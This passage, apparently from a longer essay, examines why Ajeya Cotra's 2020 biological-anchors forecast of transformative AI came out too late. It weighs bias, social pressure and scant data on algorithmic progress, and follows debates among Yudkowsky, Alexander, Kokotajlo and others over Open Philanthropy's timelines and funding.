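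This doesn't fully dismiss the suspicion, because a forecaster can favour early dates and still give one that is too late if progress is faster than anyone expected. A fairer test compares Cotra's choice with the evidence she had in 2020. The main study she relied on gave 16 months, and she chose values between two and three and a half years. Someone using their judgement to favour early dates would have kept the 16 months or shortened it.

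How much this should change a reader's mind depends on how often a biased author would make such a choice, compared with an unbiased one. To use invented rates, if an author who leaned toward early timelines would have lengthened the halving time one time in five, and an author without that leaning would have done so half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.4. A reader who had put the chance of the leaning at 50 per cent should then lower it to 29 per cent. Cotra might still have leaned early in choosing the weights on her anchors, which no measurement has tested.

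A second possibility is that Cotra felt pressure to produce a date that respectable people would accept. If so, we would expect her to have chosen assumptions that gave later dates wherever the evidence left room, as she did with algorithms and when she raised the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸ FLOP.

There is also some evidence that people close to Open Philanthropy were reluctant to discuss early dates. Under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone recalls a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with the organisation or advised it on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others would conclude AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. The account is anonymous and doesn't name the speakers, and their motive was to avoid speeding up AI, not to look respectable.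 If the account is accurate, the dates people gave in public may have been later than the ones they believed.

Cotra's projection of a $1 billion training run in 2025 is harder to explain in this way. Another reply to Yudkowsky compares it with superforecasters' 2022 predictions that the most expensive run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. An author trying to sound sober could have chosen a much smaller budget without anyone objecting.

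The third explanation is that Cotra made an ordinary error because she had little data. It predicts that her largest error would be in the least-researched input, which it was. It also predicts that people with different loyalties would make comparable mistakes, as the superforecasters did on spending. A lack of data doesn't explain why the smaller errors also made the predicted date too late, but a common cause could. If nearly everyone underestimated how much effort would go into AI after 2020, several inputs would all be too low.

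Thin data also don't fully explain the error about algorithmic progress, because Cotra departed from the data she had. She gave sensible reasons why progress might be slower on a transformative model than on a benchmark, but didn't mention that a harder task might leave more room for improvement. She may have overlooked this, as a careful person easily can, or she may have been reluctant to reach a startling conclusion. The published record doesn't show which, but it does make a leaning toward early timelines the least likely of the three explanations.

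### The dispute over Cotra's freedom to adjust

A commenter on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten suspected that "social pressures and vibes" had more or less determined Cotra's answer in advance. The commenter suggested that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have changed other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to deception, and wasn't sure whether this explanation was right.

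Alexander replied that looking into the history had made him believe this less. He wrote that Hernandez and Brown's paper was the only study of algorithmic progress at the time, so Cotra had little freedom to choose another number, and that her other inputs were more or less correct. He granted that she had rounded the figure towards slower progress, but thought the date would have been far too late even if she had rounded it the other way. He added that anyone can make this accusation about any claim, and nobody can completely rule it out.

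Cotra had more freedom than Alexander allows. She also cited Grace's paper, though it was less useful, and Hernandez and Brown's own results for transformers supported a faster rate. A slight rounding in the other direction wouldn't have helped much, as Alexander rightly says, but the table shows that an adjustment in that direction as large as the one she made would have brought her almost exactly to Epoch AI's measurement. She had no particular reason to make it in 2020, so this shows only that the evidence left room for very different inputs.

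The commenter's answer to Alexander drew on Cotra's 2022 update, which lists about five changes that shorten her timelines, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. Reasonable versions of the model could therefore have given earlier dates all along. Cotra's update put the chance of transformative AI at 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, compared with about 8 per cent before 2030 and 47 per cent before 2050 in the original model. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Her main reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in AI.

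Kokotajlo provides a more direct demonstration in a reply under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet when it was new, changing each parameter to what he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can produce either 2030 or 2050, people don't just admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that he thought working with the model had changed his own intuitions, though he agreed that people have a strong general tendency to fit models to what they already believe.

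Even a new finding can leave an author free to move the date in either direction. In 2022, researchers reported that the amount of training data should grow in proportion to a network's size, whereas Cotra had assumed that it grows more slowly. Readers discussing *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* drew opposite conclusions from this result. One worried that a transformative model would need more text than is publicly available. Another argued that the brain may be far larger than it would need to be if it had more data, so a much smaller network might match it. A third rejected that argument.

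The fact that Cotra could adjust the model does not show that social pressure determined how she adjusted it. Her update is mixed evidence. According to the commenter, Cotra wrote that most of her changes came from thinking and talking with people, not from events in the world, and the commenter found it suspicious that they went the same way as opinion around her. But if she had been keeping the model to a fixed answer, she should have offset new arguments for early dates with other changes, and instead her median moved by ten years. She also published the update months before the release of ChatGPT, and the commenter acknowledged that the largest shift in opinion came later. Someone who believes social pressure shaped the update can reply that opinion in her own circle had already begun to move. The commenter admitted that the hypothesis was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

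The commenter thought this work was "fairer game" for criticism because Cotra did it at Open Philanthropy rather than independently, especially since several of the organisation's reports seemed to have similar problems. A pattern of errors across reports would be better evidence than the author's employer. But the commenter's other example was Carlsmith's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and no outcome has yet shown that estimate to be too low. Davidson's model, also from Open Philanthropy, repeated Cotra's error on algorithms but gave an earlier date.

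Another reader of the essay had long suspected that forecasters predicted AI early because they wanted to live to see it. After seeing Cotra's error, this reader thought the bias had run the other way. Someone who had corrected her date in 2020 for the bias this reader first suspected would have moved it later, further from the date implied by the measured growth rates.

### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

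In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky makes the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism put AI too far in the future and the chance of disaster too low. He believes that they reached these views by invalid reasoning, and that the views controlled their funding and crowded out better ones. His main example of a bad timeline is Cotra's median of about 30 years. He asked insiders for evidence that people with shorter timelines had real power over money or publicity before ChatGPT, and said that evidence that dissent was merely tolerated would not change his mind.

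Some of those who replied conceded part of the charge. A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that a 30-year median was a fair summary of the organisation's view around 2020. The person who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 pointed to a public statement from 2021 that put the chance of transformative AI at 50 per cent by 2060 and at least 10 per cent by 2036. He now puts it at more than 50 per cent by about 2031. His 2021 median was later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with her tended to expect AI even later.

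The claim about funding holds up less well. The same person said that he had spent much of his time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained, and that a 10 per cent chance by 2036 was enough reason to act urgently. Others agreed that grants had often targeted scenarios in which AI arrives early, because those seemed easier to influence. The researcher from the funded centre also remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because staff didn't want grantees to adopt the funder's beliefs. These accounts are not neutral, since they come from people who worked for the organisation or received its money. But they describe decisions and documents that somebody could check, and Yudkowsky had asked for this kind of inside information.

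The history of Davidson's model is the best evidence against a pressure to publish only late dates. Its shorter timeline appeared two months after ChatGPT, but someone who helped build the model said that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT came out. If so, Open Philanthropy was paying for work that gave an earlier date while such dates were still unfashionable, even though the timing of publication might suggest that it waited until they were acceptable.

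Yudkowsky also suspected that superforecasters hired by Open Philanthropy had told it what it wanted to hear. Someone replied that forecasters trying to please the organisation should have predicted faster progress, since its own staff expected more. Yudkowsky suggested that a cautious funder might secretly welcome later forecasts than its own. The other person answered that a funder could just as easily want more extreme forecasts than its own, so that it looks moderate. Yudkowsky partly gave way, accepting that the superforecasters might simply have been worse than Open Philanthropy at predicting AI.

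Yudkowsky's objection to the reasoning doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He had argued years earlier that comparing AI with the brain's computation was unsound, and that researchers would probably find some new approach before Cotra's date. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that her argument doesn't assume AI will come from present methods and allows for a change of approach. In his retrospective, Alexander judges that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner, but that progress has so far come mainly from the scaling that Cotra's model describes and not from a new approach. Yudkowsky's being right about the direction of the error is some evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't establish that he is right about its cause.

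Yudkowsky's own expectations may not turn out better, either. One respondent inferred from a bet and a tweet that he expected AI capable of killing everyone by about 2028 to 2030, and calculated that Cotra's date will be closer if such AI arrives after 2037. Yudkowsky objected that his actual position had been that nobody knew, and that he had called her timelines too long only because people insisted he name a direction.

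### What readers found by inspecting the model

At least two people noticed the weak input well before Crox scored it. Nostalgebraist quoted Cotra's admission that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and warned readers to be correspondingly sceptical of her forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, though Astral Codex Ten notes that he had two more years of data. He also objected that the model used fixed values for the rates at which algorithms improve and prices fall, instead of ranges that could change over time. This made the result overconfident even if the fixed values were good guesses.

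Neither objection relied on where Cotra worked. They identified a particular input and a way to improve it, whereas her affiliation with Open Philanthropy could at most have suggested which way her choices might lean. A reader who thought her community was excited about AI would have guessed the wrong direction, and would probably have begun by doubting the projection of a billion-dollar training run, which turned out to be one of the better inputs. Someone who instead suspected the institution of caution would have guessed correctly, but would still have had to work out whether the error lay in the algorithmic input, the raised lifetime anchor, the spending ceiling or the weights.

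Cotra's own text was a better guide to the error than suspicion of her community, because in it she named the component she had studied least. Anyone could then have changed that number in her spreadsheet and seen the date move by years. Suspicion might have given somebody a reason to open the spreadsheet and to ask why the summary of Grace's paper came from Christiano. But that summary allowed halving times as short as 13 months, so it wasn't the source of the slow rate.

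Scrutiny of the model was far from perfect. Nostalgebraist made the point about algorithms almost in passing, to support a different complaint about Moore's Law. Many other critics focused on the strange anchors, which mattered less. Alexander praised the model in 2022 without seeing how much depended on this one number.

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reported a further problem, found by David Schneider-Joseph, with how Cotra estimated the efficiency gap between AI and the brain. She had compared natural things with artificial ones, such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same estimate twenty years earlier or later. Alexander wondered whether everybody had missed this. A participant in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post had proposed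 testing the comparisons by repeating them with the technology of 1950 or 2000 to see whether the gap stayed the same.
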